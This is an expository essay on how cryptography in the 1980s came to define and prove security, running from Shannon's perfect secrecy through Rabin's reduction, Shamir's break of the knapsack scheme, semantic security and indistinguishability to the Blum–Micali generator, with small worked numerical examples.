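# How cryptography learned to define and prove security in the 1980s, and what carries over to evaluating AI systems

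## Cryptography before 1982: schemes, attacks and no definition of security

Cryptography is the study of communication in the presence of an adversary, who may listen in, tamper or cheat. Its oldest task is encryption, in which a sender converts a readable message into a ciphertext that only the intended receiver can convert back. Cryptographers also design digital signatures, which let anyone check who wrote a message, and protocols that let people who distrust one another vote, pay or play cards at a distance.

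For most of its history, cryptography had no agreed definition of a secure scheme. The *Technical Perspective* on provable security in Communications of the ACM describes how a scheme used to count as secure until an attack broke it, which could be too late for the people relying on it. In the 1980s cryptographers began to define what a scheme has to achieve and against which attacks, name a mathematical problem they believed to be hard, and prove that any successful attack would solve that problem. Wigderson (2008), in *Brief History of the Foundations of Cryptography*, calls the 1980s the first decade of the field. Most of the tools for this change existed by 1979, as did an older definition of security that was exact but impractical.

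### Secret keys and perfect secrecy

In traditional encryption, the sender and the receiver meet beforehand and agree on a secret key. Goldwasser and Bellare (2001), in *Lecture Notes on Cryptography*, start with the substitution cipher, where the key is a secret reshuffling of the alphabet and the sender replaces each letter with its counterpart. The adversary may know how the cipher works but not the key. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but the adversary can find the right one from a moderate amount of ciphertext because substitution preserves letter frequencies. The letter e, for example, makes up 13 percent of English text whatever symbol replaces it.

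The one-time pad does much better. Its key is a string of random bits as long as the message, and the sender flips each message bit where the pad has a 1. The message 1011 with the pad 0110 becomes 1101. An eavesdropper who sees 1101 learns nothing about which four-bit message was sent, because each one would encrypt to 1101 under exactly one pad, and all pads are equally likely.

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, turned this observation into a definition. A cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext does not change the probability the adversary assigns to each possible message. No amount of computing power helps the adversary break such a cipher. Shannon described the work in a classified report in September 1945 and published it in 1949, according to History of Information's *Claude Shannon Writes the Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*.

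He also proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as possible messages. If no key could turn a particular message into a given ciphertext, an adversary who saw that ciphertext could rule the message out, so every message must have a key that encrypts it to that ciphertext. These keys must all be different, because the receiver could not decrypt if one key encrypted two messages to the same ciphertext. A key for n-bit messages therefore needs at least n bits, and people who want to exchange a million bits in secret must first exchange a million bits of key in secret. They cannot use a shorter pad twice, because an eavesdropper could combine the two ciphertexts to cancel the pad and see every position where the messages differ.

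### Public keys

Even short keys are a nuisance to distribute, because each pair of users needs its own. A network of a thousand subscribers needs about half a million keys. In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), Diffie and Hellman proposed splitting the key in two. Each user publishes one half, the public key, and keeps the other, the private key, secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only its owner can decrypt it. The same pair of keys can produce a digital signature. The owner applies the private key to a message, and anyone can verify that the owner did so by reversing the operation with the public key.

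They needed a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert without a secret. They compared it to a combination lock, which anyone who knows the combination can open in seconds but which takes a skilled locksmith hours.

No public-key scheme can have perfect secrecy, because the public key determines the private key and an unlimited search would find it. Security therefore has to mean that the search takes too long. In the Diffie-Hellman method for agreeing on a key over an open line, an honest user working with a b-bit prime performs at most 2b multiplications, while the best attack Diffie and Hellman knew of took about 2^(b/2) operations. For b = 200, that is 400 multiplications for the user and 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰, operations for the attacker.

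Here the number b is the security parameter, which sets how much work honest users do and how much work a break should take. Moving from 200 to 400 bits doubles the user's work to 800 multiplications and, on the same estimate, squares the attacker's. An algorithm is efficient if some polynomial in the security parameter bounds its running time. An algorithm that takes b³ steps, or 8 million at b = 200, is efficient, but one that takes 2^(b/2) steps is not. A probability is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. The chance of guessing a b-bit key, 2⁻ᵇ, is negligible, and at b = 200 it is about 6 in 10⁶¹. A success rate of 1/b³ is not negligible, because at b = 200 it is one in 8 million and an efficient attacker can try 8 million times. An adversary is any algorithm, within a stated limit on its resources, that tries to make the scheme fail. If the limit is 2⁸⁰ operations,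 this includes every attack that finishes within it, even those nobody has invented yet.

Estimates based on the best known attack become outdated. Diffie (1988), in *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*, estimated that forcing an attacker to perform 2¹⁰⁰ operations required a prime of about 1,000 bits, five times the length estimated in 1976.

### RSA, Rabin and the first reduction

Diffie and Hellman had no trapdoor function that would do for encryption. Three researchers at MIT found one in May 1977 and described it in Rivest, Shamir and Adleman's *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-Key Cryptosystems*. The scheme, RSA, uses remainders after division by a number N that is the product of two secret primes. Diffie gives a miniature example with the primes 17 and 31, so N = 527, a public exponent of 7 and a private exponent of 343:

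2⁷ mod 527 = 128, and 128³⁴³ mod 527 = 2.

Encrypting the message 2 gives 128, and decrypting 128 gives 2 again. Anyone who can factor N can compute the private exponent, but nobody knew how to factor N when its primes had a hundred digits or so. Nobody had ruled out an easier attack, though, one that undoes the seventh power without finding the factors.

Rabin (1979), in *Digitalized Signatures and Public-Key Functions as Intractable as Factorization*, proved that anyone who can invert a similar function can factor its modulus n. In simplified form, the function squares the message and takes the remainder modulo n, where n is again a product of two secret primes.

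The proof can be worked by hand with n = 527. Suppose we have a program that finds square roots modulo 527. We pick a random number, say 100, and give the program only the remainder of its square, 514. Modulo 527, 514 has four square roots, 100, 427, 117 and 410, and nothing in the input indicates which one we started with. If the program returns 117, we subtract 100 and get 17, a prime factor of 527. If it returns 410, the difference is 310, whose greatest common divisor with 527 is 31, the other prime factor. If it returns 100 or 427, the attempt fails and we try again with a new random number. The method works because y² − x² = (y − x)(y + x). When n divides this product but divides neither y − x nor y + x, one of its two primes divides y − x and the other divides y + x.

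Half of all attempts succeed, so two calls to the program are enough on average. If the program takes F(n) steps, Rabin's factoring method takes an expected 2F(n) + 2 log₂ n steps.

This is a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful attack on a scheme into a solution of the problem assumed hard. If nobody can factor n in reasonable time, then nobody has a fast program for inverting Rabin's function, because the reduction would turn any such program into a way to factor n, however the program worked. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. It is a hardness assumption, and the reduction leaves it as the only source of doubt about whether the function is hard to invert. Mathematicians had already studied factoring for centuries for reasons unrelated to cryptography.

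Rabin's second theorem, which later proved important, extends the result to programs that work for only some squares. If the program works for only one square in a thousand, factoring takes about 2,000F(n) steps, which is still feasible if F(n) is small. So if factoring is hard, inversion must be hard for almost all squares. Rabin explained that this matters to businesses because, if even one percent of messages were easy to forge, a criminal could have a computer search through useful payment instructions until it found an easy one. He thought this was the first proved result of its kind.

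Rabin's theorem was about a function, though, and users need the whole encryption scheme to be secure. Goldwasser and Micali's *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984) restated his proof with a "magic box" in place of the program, and objected that neither RSA nor Rabin's scheme was guaranteed to protect messages of a special form or partial information about a message.

### What "secure" meant: the knapsack scheme

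Most designers had no theorem like Rabin's. Diffie and Hellman recount that sixteenth- and seventeenth-century mathematicians defended their ciphers by counting the possible keys, but others kept breaking those ciphers, and "certification via cryptanalytic assault" replaced proof. People came to trust a cipher when experts had tried and failed to break it. The knapsack scheme, which Ralph Merkle and Hellman published in 1978, shows how unreliable that trust could be.

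The knapsack problem is to find which numbers in a list of whole numbers, called weights, add up to a given total. In general it is NP-complete, meaning that an efficient method for every case would give efficient methods for all problems whose solutions are easy to check. But it is easy when each weight is larger than the sum of those before it, as in Diffie's example, where the secret weights are 171, 197, 459, 1191 and 2410. For the total 3798, the solution must include 2410, because the other weights add up to only 2018. That leaves 1388, so it must include 1191 for the same reason, and the remaining 197 is on the list.

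The owner of the key disguises the easy list by multiplying each weight by 2550 and keeping the remainder modulo 8443. The results, 5457, 4213, 5316, 6013 and 7439, have no obvious pattern and serve as the public key. To send the bits 01011, the sender adds the second, fourth and fifth public weights and transmits 17665. The owner reverses the multiplication to get 3798, then finds which weights in the easy list add up to it. Anyone else has to work from the public weights, which seems to be a hard problem.

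The scheme was fast and appeared secure. With a hundred weights, it ran more than 100 times faster than RSA, according to Odlyzko's *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems*. Merkle pinned a note to his office offering $100 to anyone who could break it. In *On the Security of the Merkle-Hellman Cryptographic Scheme*, Shamir and Zippel (1978) broke a simplified version but reported that the full one seemed to resist their attack. Shamir also showed, in *The Cryptographic Security of Compact Knapsacks*, that under certain assumptions finding the hidden trapdoor was as hard as the general knapsack problem.

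In March 1982 the same Adi Shamir announced that he had broken it. The idea, as Odlyzko explains it, is that the disguise leaves a numerical trace. Write M for the secret modulus and U for the number that reverses the secret multiplication. For each public weight a, with secret weight b behind it, there is a whole number k such that aU − kM = b. Divide by aM:

U/M − k/a = b/(aM).

For the smallest secret weights the right-hand side is tiny, around 2^(−3n) for a list of n weights at the recommended sizes. Several fractions with publicly known denominators are therefore all very close to the same unknown ratio, U/M. In the toy key, U/M is 3950/8443 = 0.467843, and the first two public weights give 2553/5457 = 0.467840 and 1971/4213 = 0.467838. At full size, fractions this close together are so rare that their closeness usually determines the numerators k. Shamir found these numerators using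 Hendrik Lenstra's recent method for efficiently solving systems of inequalities in a fixed number of whole-number unknowns. The attacker can then compute a ratio close enough to U/M to turn the public weights back into an easy list, which generally differs from the owner's but decrypts just as well.

Shamir had solved only the special knapsack instances that users of the scheme published, and the general problem was as hard as ever. Diffie and Hellman had seen this danger in 1976, when they warned that the theory showed only that knapsacks were probably hard in the worst case. *Scientific American* reported in August 1982 that Shamir had solved the knapsack problem itself, an error that Lenstra corrected in *Integer Programming and Cryptography*.

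Cryptographers first tried to patch the scheme. Gustavus Simmons proposed choosing the multiplier and modulus more carefully, but soon learned that Shamir's approach extended to a far larger class of knapsacks. At the Crypto '82 conference, Leonard Adleman, the A in RSA, used an Apple II computer to break a challenge key set on the first night. Merkle paid the $100 and offered $1,000 for breaking a version that repeats the disguise several times with fresh numbers. Diffie recalls that Ernie Brickell collected the $1,000 in the summer of 1984, after breaking a system with forty rounds of disguise in about an hour on a Cray-1 supercomputer.

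The original argument for the knapsack scheme's security was clearly weaker than Rabin's theorem. It relied on NP-completeness, which concerns the hardest list anyone could write down, while Rabin's reduction applies to the numbers that users publish and covers an attacker who succeeds only one time in a thousand. Nobody had settled what counted as a break, either. If a break had meant recovering the owner's secret key, Shamir's attack would not have counted, because it finds a substitute key.

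### From 1982 to 1991

Goldwasser and Micali, then students at Berkeley, presented the first version of their encryption paper in May 1982, two months after Shamir's announcement. The rest of the change took about a decade, partly because colleagues were slow to see the point. Goldreich (2019), in *Preface to Shafi & Silvio's book*, recalls that most researchers failed to understand the work on interactive proofs for three years, and that the conference which finally accepted it in 1985 put it in a session on formal verification. The main papers, by year of first publication except where noted, are these:

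- 1982: Goldwasser and Micali define what an encryption scheme must hide and prove that a scheme hides it. Manuel Blum and Micali, and separately Andrew Yao, define when computer-generated bits are as good as random ones.
- 1984: Oded Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali extend the definition from strings of bits to functions.
- 1985: Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff define interactive proofs. With them comes soundness, the requirement that a false statement passes with at most a small stated probability whatever the prover does, and also zero knowledge.
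- 1986: Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson construct zero-knowledge proofs for every statement that has an easily checked written proof.
- 1987: The same three show how people who distrust one another can carry out any joint computation.
- 1988: Goldwasser, Micali and Ronald Rivest publish the full version of their 1984 work on signatures, which defines forgery and gives a scheme that resists an attacker who can choose messages and have them signed.
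- 1990: Moni Naor and Moti Yung construct public-key encryption that survives an attacker who could have ciphertexts decrypted beforehand.
- 1991: Rackoff and Daniel Simon let the attacker go on asking for decryptions after seeing the ciphertext under attack. In April the US standards agency, in NIST (1991), includes an introduction to zero-knowledge protocols in its survey of public-key cryptography.

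## Stating the goal: what an encryption scheme must hide

Goldwasser and Micali arrived at their definition of secure encryption through a problem about poker. Robert Floyd, a computer scientist at Stanford, had asked whether two people who do not trust each other could play a fair game over the telephone. In *Mental Poker*, Shamir, Rivest and Adleman (1979) proved that this is impossible if the players have unlimited computing power, then gave a protocol for players who cannot feasibly break the encryption it uses.

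### Poker by telephone

After a fair deal, each player knows their own hand and nothing about the other's, except that the two hands have no card in common. The impossibility proof uses a deck of three cards, from which Alice and Bob get one each. Given all the messages they have exchanged, there is a list of cards that Alice could be holding. The list can't have only one card, because the messages would then reveal hers, and it can't have all three, because she could then be holding the same card as Bob. It must therefore have exactly two cards, and so must Bob's list. But two lists of two cards from a deck of three always overlap, so the same messages could have left both players with the same card.

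In the proof, Bob has unlimited time to work out what the messages imply. The protocol of Shamir and colleagues gets around the proof by making that work take too long. The players agree on a large prime p and on a number M to represent each card. A player with secret key K encrypts M by computing Mᴷ mod p. If both players encrypt a card, they can remove the two layers of encryption in either order.

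Bob encrypts all 52 cards, shuffles them and sends them to Alice. She picks five at random and sends them back, and he decrypts them to see his hand. She then picks five others, adds her own encryption and sends them to Bob, who removes his encryption and returns them. She removes hers to see her hand. Rabin compared this to cards in padlocked boxes, where each player can take off only their own padlock. After the game, the players reveal their keys and check that nobody cheated.

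Richard Lipton found that the players could learn something about the hidden cards, even though nobody knew how to recover a key or decrypt a card. A number is a quadratic residue modulo p if it is the remainder when some square is divided by p. Modulo 11, the residues are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9, and the non-residues are 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10. This cipher raises each card to an odd power, the key, which never turns a residue into a non-residue or the reverse. With the key 3, the card 4 becomes 9 and the card 2 becomes 8. With the key 7, they become 5 and 7. Whatever the key, 4 encrypts to a residue and 2 to a non-residue.

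Alice can quickly test whether a number is a residue modulo a prime, so she can sort Bob's encrypted deck into two piles and know which cards belong in each. In an example from Goldwasser's *Zero knowledge probabilistic proof systems*, the high cards are in one pile and the low cards in the other, and this single bit per card is enough to ruin the game. The players could avoid this leak by representing cards only with residues, but they would have no reason to think it was the only one. In *Cheating at Mental Poker*, Coppersmith described two more ways to cheat against careless versions of the scheme. One works when p − 1 has a small prime divisor, and the other when the cheater gets to pad the card names with random-looking bits.

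Goldwasser and Micali came across the problem in Manuel Blum's number theory course at Berkeley and set out to find a protocol that hid all partial information about the cards. Goldwasser recalls that at first they did not think of this as encryption (Rosen, 2017, *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Shafi Goldwasser*). They wanted a way to write down a 0 or a 1 so that nobody could tell which it was. When they had one, they showed it to Richard Karp, who asked about other kinds of partial information. To answer him, they had to define partial information.

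### Two objections to trapdoor functions

Goldwasser and Micali's first paper, *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (1982), compares a trapdoor function to a handkerchief over someone's face. The handkerchief hides the person's identity from most people but not from their mother, and even a stranger can still see their height and hair color. Similarly, a function that is hard to invert in general may be easy to invert on messages of a special form, such as English sentences, and it may reveal part of a message even when nobody can recover the whole.

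Rabin's theorem does not answer the objection about special messages. It covers programs that invert his function for only a small fraction of squares, but Goldwasser and Micali pointed out that this is a fraction of all squares, and real messages are a tiny subset of the numbers below n. Suppose a program decrypts every real message and nothing else. To factor n, Rabin's reduction needs the program to return a different square root from the one we started with. If we start from a random number that is not a message, its other roots almost certainly are not messages either, so the program returns nothing. If we start from a message, the program returns that same message, so we still don't get a factor.

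Such programs are easy to write when there are few possible messages. If a bank uses a million different payment orders, anyone can square all of them modulo n, store the results in a table and look up each ciphertext. The table decrypts every order the bank sends, but it is useless for factoring because, with a 1,024-bit modulus, the chance that a random number is one of the orders is about 1 in 10³⁰².

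Any encryption function that always gives the same ciphertext for the same message reveals partial information about the message. For example, an eavesdropper can see whether the ciphertext is even, and because the message determines the ciphertext, this is a fact about the message. Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, concedes that it is not an interesting fact. But a designer who promises to hide all partial information has to hide this too, or find a principled way to say which facts matter.

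### Sending one bit

The difficulty is clearest when the message is a single bit. Suppose Bob wants to send Alice a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. He wants no eavesdropper to be able to guess it correctly 51 percent of the time. He has Alice's encryption function, which is hard to invert. Goldwasser and Micali considered the obvious ways to use it.

Encrypting a long random number with Bob's bit at a publicly agreed position may not hide the bit, because a function can be hard to invert and still reveal a particular bit of its input. The standard example is gˣ mod p, where the powers of g run through all the nonzero remainders. Recovering x is believed to be hard, but x is even exactly when the result is a quadratic residue. Modulo 11 with g = 2, the exponent 6 gives 9, a residue, and the exponent 7 gives 7, a non-residue. Lipton also used quadratic residues to attack the poker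 protocol.

Donald Johnson suggested hiding the position as well. Bob makes a 100-bit number, puts his bit at a random position from 8 to 100, records the position in the first seven bits, and fills the rest at random. If the function reveals those seven bits and one of the other 93, the eavesdropper sees Bob's bit one time in 93 and otherwise guesses, for a success rate of 50.5 percent. If the function reveals two of the 93 bits, the rate rises to 51.1 percent, which is over Bob's limit.

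Hiding the bit in a cleverer place, such as the exclusive-or of all the digits of x, has the same weakness. Assuming that nobody can compute the whole of x does not imply that any particular bit of x, or combination of bits, is hard to compute. Bob needs either a different assumption or a proof that anyone who could compute his bit could also compute x.

### Semantic security

In their 1984 paper, Goldwasser and Micali set the goal that whatever an eavesdropper can efficiently compute about a message from its ciphertext, the eavesdropper could also have computed without the ciphertext. They called this semantic security and explained it with three guessing games. A security game is a written experiment between a scheme and an adversary, with a rule for when the adversary has won.

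Suppose a client sends a broker one of three orders: "buy" with probability 70 percent, "sell" with 20 percent and "hold" with 10 percent. The adversary knows these probabilities and the public key. Let f be any function of the message, such as the order itself or whether it calls for a trade.

- **Game 1.** The client picks an order at random, and the adversary has to guess f of it without seeing anything. The best strategy is to name the most likely value. This wins 70 percent of the time if f is the order itself, and 90 percent if f is whether the client is trading.
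- **Game 2.** The adversary also gets an encryption of the order before guessing.
- **Game 3.** The adversary gets the encryption and also chooses f, after seeing the public key but before the client picks the order.

An adversary's advantage is how much more often it wins Game 3 than anyone could by guessing in Game 1. The scheme is semantically secure if every efficient adversary's advantage is negligible, for any set of messages with any probabilities.

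Game 3 is stricter than Game 2 because f can depend on the key. "Is the ciphertext of this message even?" is a function of this kind, so the trivial leak in deterministic encryption counts as a break. The function f does not even have to be computable. Designers do not have to decide in advance which facts about a message are sensitive, which is useful because they seldom know what the messages will be about.

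The definition also allows for what the adversary already knows. If 70 percent of messages are "buy", an eavesdropper who always guesses "buy" is right 70 percent of the time however good the encryption is, so this doesn't count against the scheme. Shannon's perfect secrecy makes the same allowance, and semantic security is a version of it for adversaries with limited computing power. The earlier definition in the 1982 paper covered only yes-or-no facts that are easy to compute from the message, and the paper's proof assumed that all messages were equally likely.

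### Polynomial security, or indistinguishability

Semantic security describes what users want well, but it is awkward to prove because it covers every function and every set of messages. The 1984 paper gives another definition, polynomial security, with two adversaries who work together. A message finder looks at the public key and chooses two messages of the same length. A line tapper then receives an encryption of one of them and outputs 0 or 1. The pair succeeds if the tapper outputs 1 noticeably more often for one message than for the other. A scheme is polynomially secure if no efficient pair succeeds.

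Cryptographers now call this property indistinguishability and usually have the tapper guess which of the two messages was encrypted. Either version is easy to convert into the other. A tapper that outputs 1 for 60 percent of the encryptions of one message and 50 percent of the encryptions of the other can use its output to guess correctly 55 percent of the time.

The definition requires messages to be indistinguishable only in pairs that an efficient finder can find. Sloan explains that this limit matters because somebody could in principle send the secret decryption key itself as a message, and for all anyone knew, an encryption of the key might reveal it. A finder that has only the public key cannot come up with that message.

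No deterministic public-key scheme can satisfy this definition. The tapper knows both messages and the public key, so it can encrypt each message and see which result matches the ciphertext, however hard the scheme is to invert. In the small RSA example with modulus 527 and public exponent 7, the message 2 always becomes 2⁷ mod 527 = 128. A tapper that has to choose between 2 and 3 can therefore be right every time by checking whether the ciphertext is 128.

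Encryption therefore has to be random, with so many ciphertexts for each message that the adversary cannot list them, but randomness alone is not enough. Goldwasser and Micali distinguished their method from earlier suggestions by others to add random bits to a message before applying a trapdoor function. This padding stops an adversary who encrypts guesses and compares the results with the ciphertext, but the function might still reveal some bits of the message.

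### Why indistinguishability is enough

Goldwasser and Micali proved that every polynomially secure scheme is semantically secure. The proof uses an adversary that breaks semantic security to build a finder and a tapper.

Suppose a program wins Game 3 with probability p + ε, where p is the best possible result in Game 1. If the program gave each answer with the same frequency whatever message was encrypted, it would do no better than blind guessing and could win with probability at most p. So it must respond differently to different messages. The paper shows that, for any reference message, there is a set of other messages, with total probability at least ε/10, for which the frequency of some answer differs by more than ε/10 from its frequency for the reference message.

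To find one of these messages, the finder picks a reference message, draws another at random, encrypts both many times, runs the program on all the ciphertexts and counts the answers. If some answer is noticeably more common for one message than for the other, the finder outputs the pair. Otherwise it draws again. If ε is 0.1, it needs at most about a hundred draws on average. The tapper then runs the program on the ciphertext it receives and outputs 1 if the program gives the answer that distinguished the pair.

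In the broker example, suppose a program identifies the order 80 percent of the time, where a blind guesser would manage 70. It might answer "buy" for 90 percent of the encryptions of "buy" and 25 percent of the encryptions of "sell". A few hundred trial encryptions are enough to detect this difference. The finder then outputs "buy" and "sell", and a tapper that guesses "buy" whenever the program answers "buy" will easily tell their encryptions apart.

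The encryption key is public, so the finder can make as many ciphertexts as it needs. It only tallies the program's outputs and never computes f, so the theorem holds even for functions that nobody can compute.

Because of the theorem, a designer can use a single test, proving that the encryptions of two messages are indistinguishable, to conclude that the scheme hides every function of every message.

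### A scheme that meets the definition

Goldwasser got the idea for the scheme during a seminar on another topic. Lipton's leak existed because residues are easy to recognize modulo a prime. Nobody knew how to efficiently recognize residues modulo a product of two secret primes, a problem Gauss had discussed in 1801.

We can work through the scheme with n = 77, the product of 7 and 11. A number is a residue modulo 77 if it is a residue modulo both primes. The public key also contains a number y that is a residue modulo neither. We can use y = 6, because 6 is not one of the residues modulo 7, which are 1, 2 and 4, and it is not a residue modulo 11 either. To encrypt a 0, the sender picks a random x with no factor in common with 77 and sends x² mod 77. To encrypt a 1, the sender picks x the same way and sends 6x² mod 77.

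| Bit | Random x | Calculation | Ciphertext | Remainder modulo 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 mod 77 | 23 | 2, a residue |
| 0 | 13 | 169 mod 77 | 15 | 1, a residue |
| 1 | 3 | 54 mod 77 | 54 | 5, a non-residue |
| 1 | 5 | 150 mod 77 | 73 | 3, a non-residue |

The receiver knows the primes and decrypts each number by checking whether its remainder modulo 7 is a residue. The bit is 0 if it is and 1 if it isn't. (Both the 1982 and the 1984 paper print this rule backwards.) An eavesdropper sees only 23, 15, 54 and 73.

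The number y has to be a non-residue modulo both primes because anyone can compute a quantity called the Jacobi symbol without knowing the factors. The symbol is −1 if a number is a residue modulo exactly one of the primes, and +1 if it is a residue modulo both or neither. If y were a residue modulo 7 only, every encryption of a 1 would have the symbol −1 and every encryption of a 0 would have +1, so the eavesdropper could read the message. With y = 6, all ciphertexts have the symbol +1. Modulo 77 there are 15 possible encryptions of 0 and 15 of 1, few enough to list, but with a 1,024-bit modulus there are about 2¹⁰²² of each.

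Bob's eavesdropper, though, needs to be right only 51 percent of the time, which might be possible even if nobody knows how to recognize residues. Goldwasser and Micali consulted the number theorist Derrick Lehmer. Goldwasser told Rosen that Lehmer said that if he had to bet, he would call small numbers residues, because many of them are perfect squares. Perfect squares are so rare among numbers as large as those used in the scheme that this gives almost no advantage.

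The paper's own argument covers every method of guessing. Suppose a program is right for 51 percent of numbers with the symbol +1. It might output "residue" for 52 percent of the residues and 50 percent of the non-residues. To test a particular number q, we multiply it by 40,000 random residues and run the program on the products. If q is a residue, the products are random residues and the program will output "residue" about 20,800 times; if q is a non-residue, the products are random non-residues and the count will be about 20,000. Chance variation is only around 100, so the count shows which kind of number q is. We can find the count to expect for residues by running the program on the squares of random numbers.

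For a given n, a program that does slightly better than chance on average can be turned into one that is almost always right about every number. This rules out the kind of failure that broke the knapsack scheme, where the general problem was hard but the instances people used were easy. The result does not show how hard one modulus is compared with another, and Goldwasser lists a similar result that covers different moduli among the open problems.

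Goldwasser and Micali also proved that publishing y does not make the problem easier. They extended the result from single bits to long messages by changing one message into another a bit at a time. The scheme is therefore polynomially secure if recognizing residues is hard, and their other theorem implies that it is then semantically secure too.

The scheme also makes messages much longer. Each bit becomes a number as long as the modulus, so with a 1,024-bit modulus a 128-bit key becomes 131,072 bits, or 16 kilobytes. RSA can send the same key in a single 1,024-bit number. *An Efficient Probabilistic Public-Key Encryption Scheme Which Hides All Partial Information* (Blum and Goldwasser, 1985) gave the first efficient scheme with this kind of secrecy, and based its security on the difficulty of factoring.

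The 1982 paper returns to poker. Each card is six encrypted bits with its own modulus, and a player draws a card by learning the factors of that modulus, without the opponent finding out which card it is. The proof covers only yes-or-no questions about a single card, and the paper defers the rest to a final version.

### A third definition, and whether agreement means anything

In the same year, Andrew Yao proposed a definition based on data compression. Alice wants to send Bob a long series of messages in as few bits as possible, and he must be able to recover them all. Both know how likely each message is. If giving both of them the ciphertexts, but not the decryption key, lets Alice send fewer bits, the ciphertexts must contain usable information about the messages. The scheme is secure if the ciphertexts reduce the number of bits by at most a negligible amount.

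Charles Rackoff found a connection between this definition and the one with a finder and a tapper. Suppose a tapper can tell two messages apart slightly better than chance, and Alice's series contains only these two, labelled 0 and 1, in random order. Without ciphertexts, she has to send Bob one bit per message. If he has the ciphertexts, she can save a bit by sending only whether each message differs from the next. For the series 1011 she sends 110, which leaves Bob with two possibilities, 1011 and its opposite, 0100. He runs the tapper on each ciphertext. If it guesses 1001, this agrees with 1011 in three places and with 0100 in one, so he chooses 1011. Over a long series, the possibility that matches more of the guesses is almost certain to be right. A scheme that is secure in Yao's sense must therefore be polynomially secure.

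Sloan, a student of Micali's at MIT, combined this with proofs of the other missing implications, some of them joint work with Micali, and Micali, Rackoff and Sloan later published the result together. One implication is almost immediate. Suppose a tapper can distinguish two messages, and a sender sends only those two, with equal probability. Someone guessing without the ciphertext is right half the time and the tapper does better, so the scheme is not semantically secure.

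As originally written, however, the three definitions were not equivalent. Goldwasser and Micali had allowed the output of the key-generating program to depend on which messages the user would send and how often. Sloan used this to build a counterexample by changing a secure scheme only for users whose messages are uniformly random n-bit strings. The changed scheme sends these users' all-zeros and all-ones messages unencrypted. A finder can choose these two messages, so the scheme is not polynomially secure. But each occurs with probability only 2⁻ⁿ, so an eavesdropper gains next to nothing on average, and the scheme still counts as semantically secure. It also passes Yao's test.

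Sloan fixed this by giving the key generator no information about the messages, so that the same scheme has to be secure for every sender. The counterexample then fails, because its scheme is insecure for a sender who uses only the two weak messages. In Yao's definition, a ciphertext might also help with compression merely because it gives Alice and Bob a shared random string, so Sloan changed the definition to give them one from the start.

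He also had to settle a question that earlier authors had neglected, whether the sender chooses the message before or after seeing the public key. If Bob makes a fresh key during a telephone call, after Alice has decided what to say, a scheme can protect every message. If Alice looks up his key in a directory, her message might depend on the key, and the definition can cover only messages that someone could efficiently compute from it. The three definitions agree within each setting, but the two settings give different notions of security.

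Sloan took the equivalence as evidence that the definition was right. This argument has some merit, because one definition is about guessing facts, one about telling messages apart and one about saving bits, so a mistake in only one of them would probably have made it disagree with the others. Giving the key generator too much information was a mistake of this kind, and comparing the definitions exposed it.

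However, the agreement among the three definitions is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been developed independently. The same two people wrote two of them, and Sloan's theoretical reason for preferring the repaired version was that it made the definitions equivalent. Because he chose that version partly to get agreement, the agreement can't count fully as evidence for it. He also preferred it for the practical reason that designers normally want a scheme to work for all messages, and few people would call his counterexample secure.

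The definitions' agreement also doesn't show that they are complete, because they can share omissions. All three compare messages of equal length, so none requires a scheme to hide how long a message is. In the residue scheme, an eavesdropper can learn the length by counting the numbers sent. All three also assume an adversary who only listens. Goldwasser and Micali warned in 1982 that an adversary might also take part in the conversation, alter other people's messages or get hold of the decoding equipment, and that their scheme was not secure against any of these.

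## Replacing "looks random" with a test: indistinguishability and the hybrid argument

In Goldwasser and Micali's game, an efficient algorithm tries to tell the encryptions of two messages apart. In 1982 Manuel Blum and Micali, and separately Yao, applied the same kind of test to random bits. Encryption needs many random bits, since the residue scheme takes a fresh random number for every bit of the message. Computers usually produce them with a generator, a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Nobody had yet defined "looks random" precisely in a way that suited cryptography.

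### Well mixed but predictable

Programmers judged random number generators by statistical tests, such as checking that zeros and ones come up about equally often. A common type of generator multiplies the last number by a constant a, adds a constant b and takes the remainder modulo n. With a = 5, b = 3 and n = 16, starting from 1, it gives 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14 and so on, and reaches every number from 0 to 15 once before it repeats. But anyone who knows n and sees 1, 8 and 11 can work out the rest. The numbers rise by 7 and then by 3, and 5 is the only multiplier that turns 7 into 3 modulo 16, so a is 5. Since 1 is followed by 8, b is 3, and the next number is 10.

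*How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits* (Blum and Micali, 1984) cites Joan Plumstead's proof that an observer can continue such a sequence without knowing a, b or n. *A Simple Unpredictable Pseudo-Random Number Generator* (Blum, Blum and Shub, 1986) shows a similar weakness in the digits of 1/P, which are well mixed but easy to extend from a short run.

Shamir had proposed a generator for which predicting the next number is as hard as inverting RSA. Blum and Micali objected that a number can be unpredictable as a whole while each of its bits is easy to guess. If someone has an independent 90 percent chance of guessing each bit of a 1,000-bit number correctly, the chance of getting the whole number right is about 2 in 10⁴⁶.

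Andrei Kolmogorov's older definition did not help either. It counts a string as random if no shorter program can produce it. A generator's output does not qualify if it is long enough, because the generator and its seed together make a shorter program.

Blum and Micali concluded instead that whether an event is random depends on how much computing the observer can do. Their example is a coin spinning in the air. Someone betting on it with only a pocket calculator will win half the time, but someone with a very fast computer that can photograph the coin and calculate its motion might win 51 percent of the time.

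### The next-bit test

In their test, an adversary who knows the generator but not the seed sees the first i bits of the output and guesses bit i + 1. The generator passes if no efficient adversary, at any position i, guesses correctly with probability more than negligibly above one half.

Blum and Micali also gave a generator that passes if discrete logarithms are hard to compute, meaning that nobody can efficiently recover x from gˣ mod p for a large prime p. We can follow it with p = 13 and g = 2. Starting from the seed 3 and applying the function repeatedly gives the chain

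3, 8, 9, 5, 6, 12.

Each number in the lower half of the range (1 to 6) becomes a 1, and each number in the upper half becomes a 0. This gives 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. The generator outputs these bits in reverse, as 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1.

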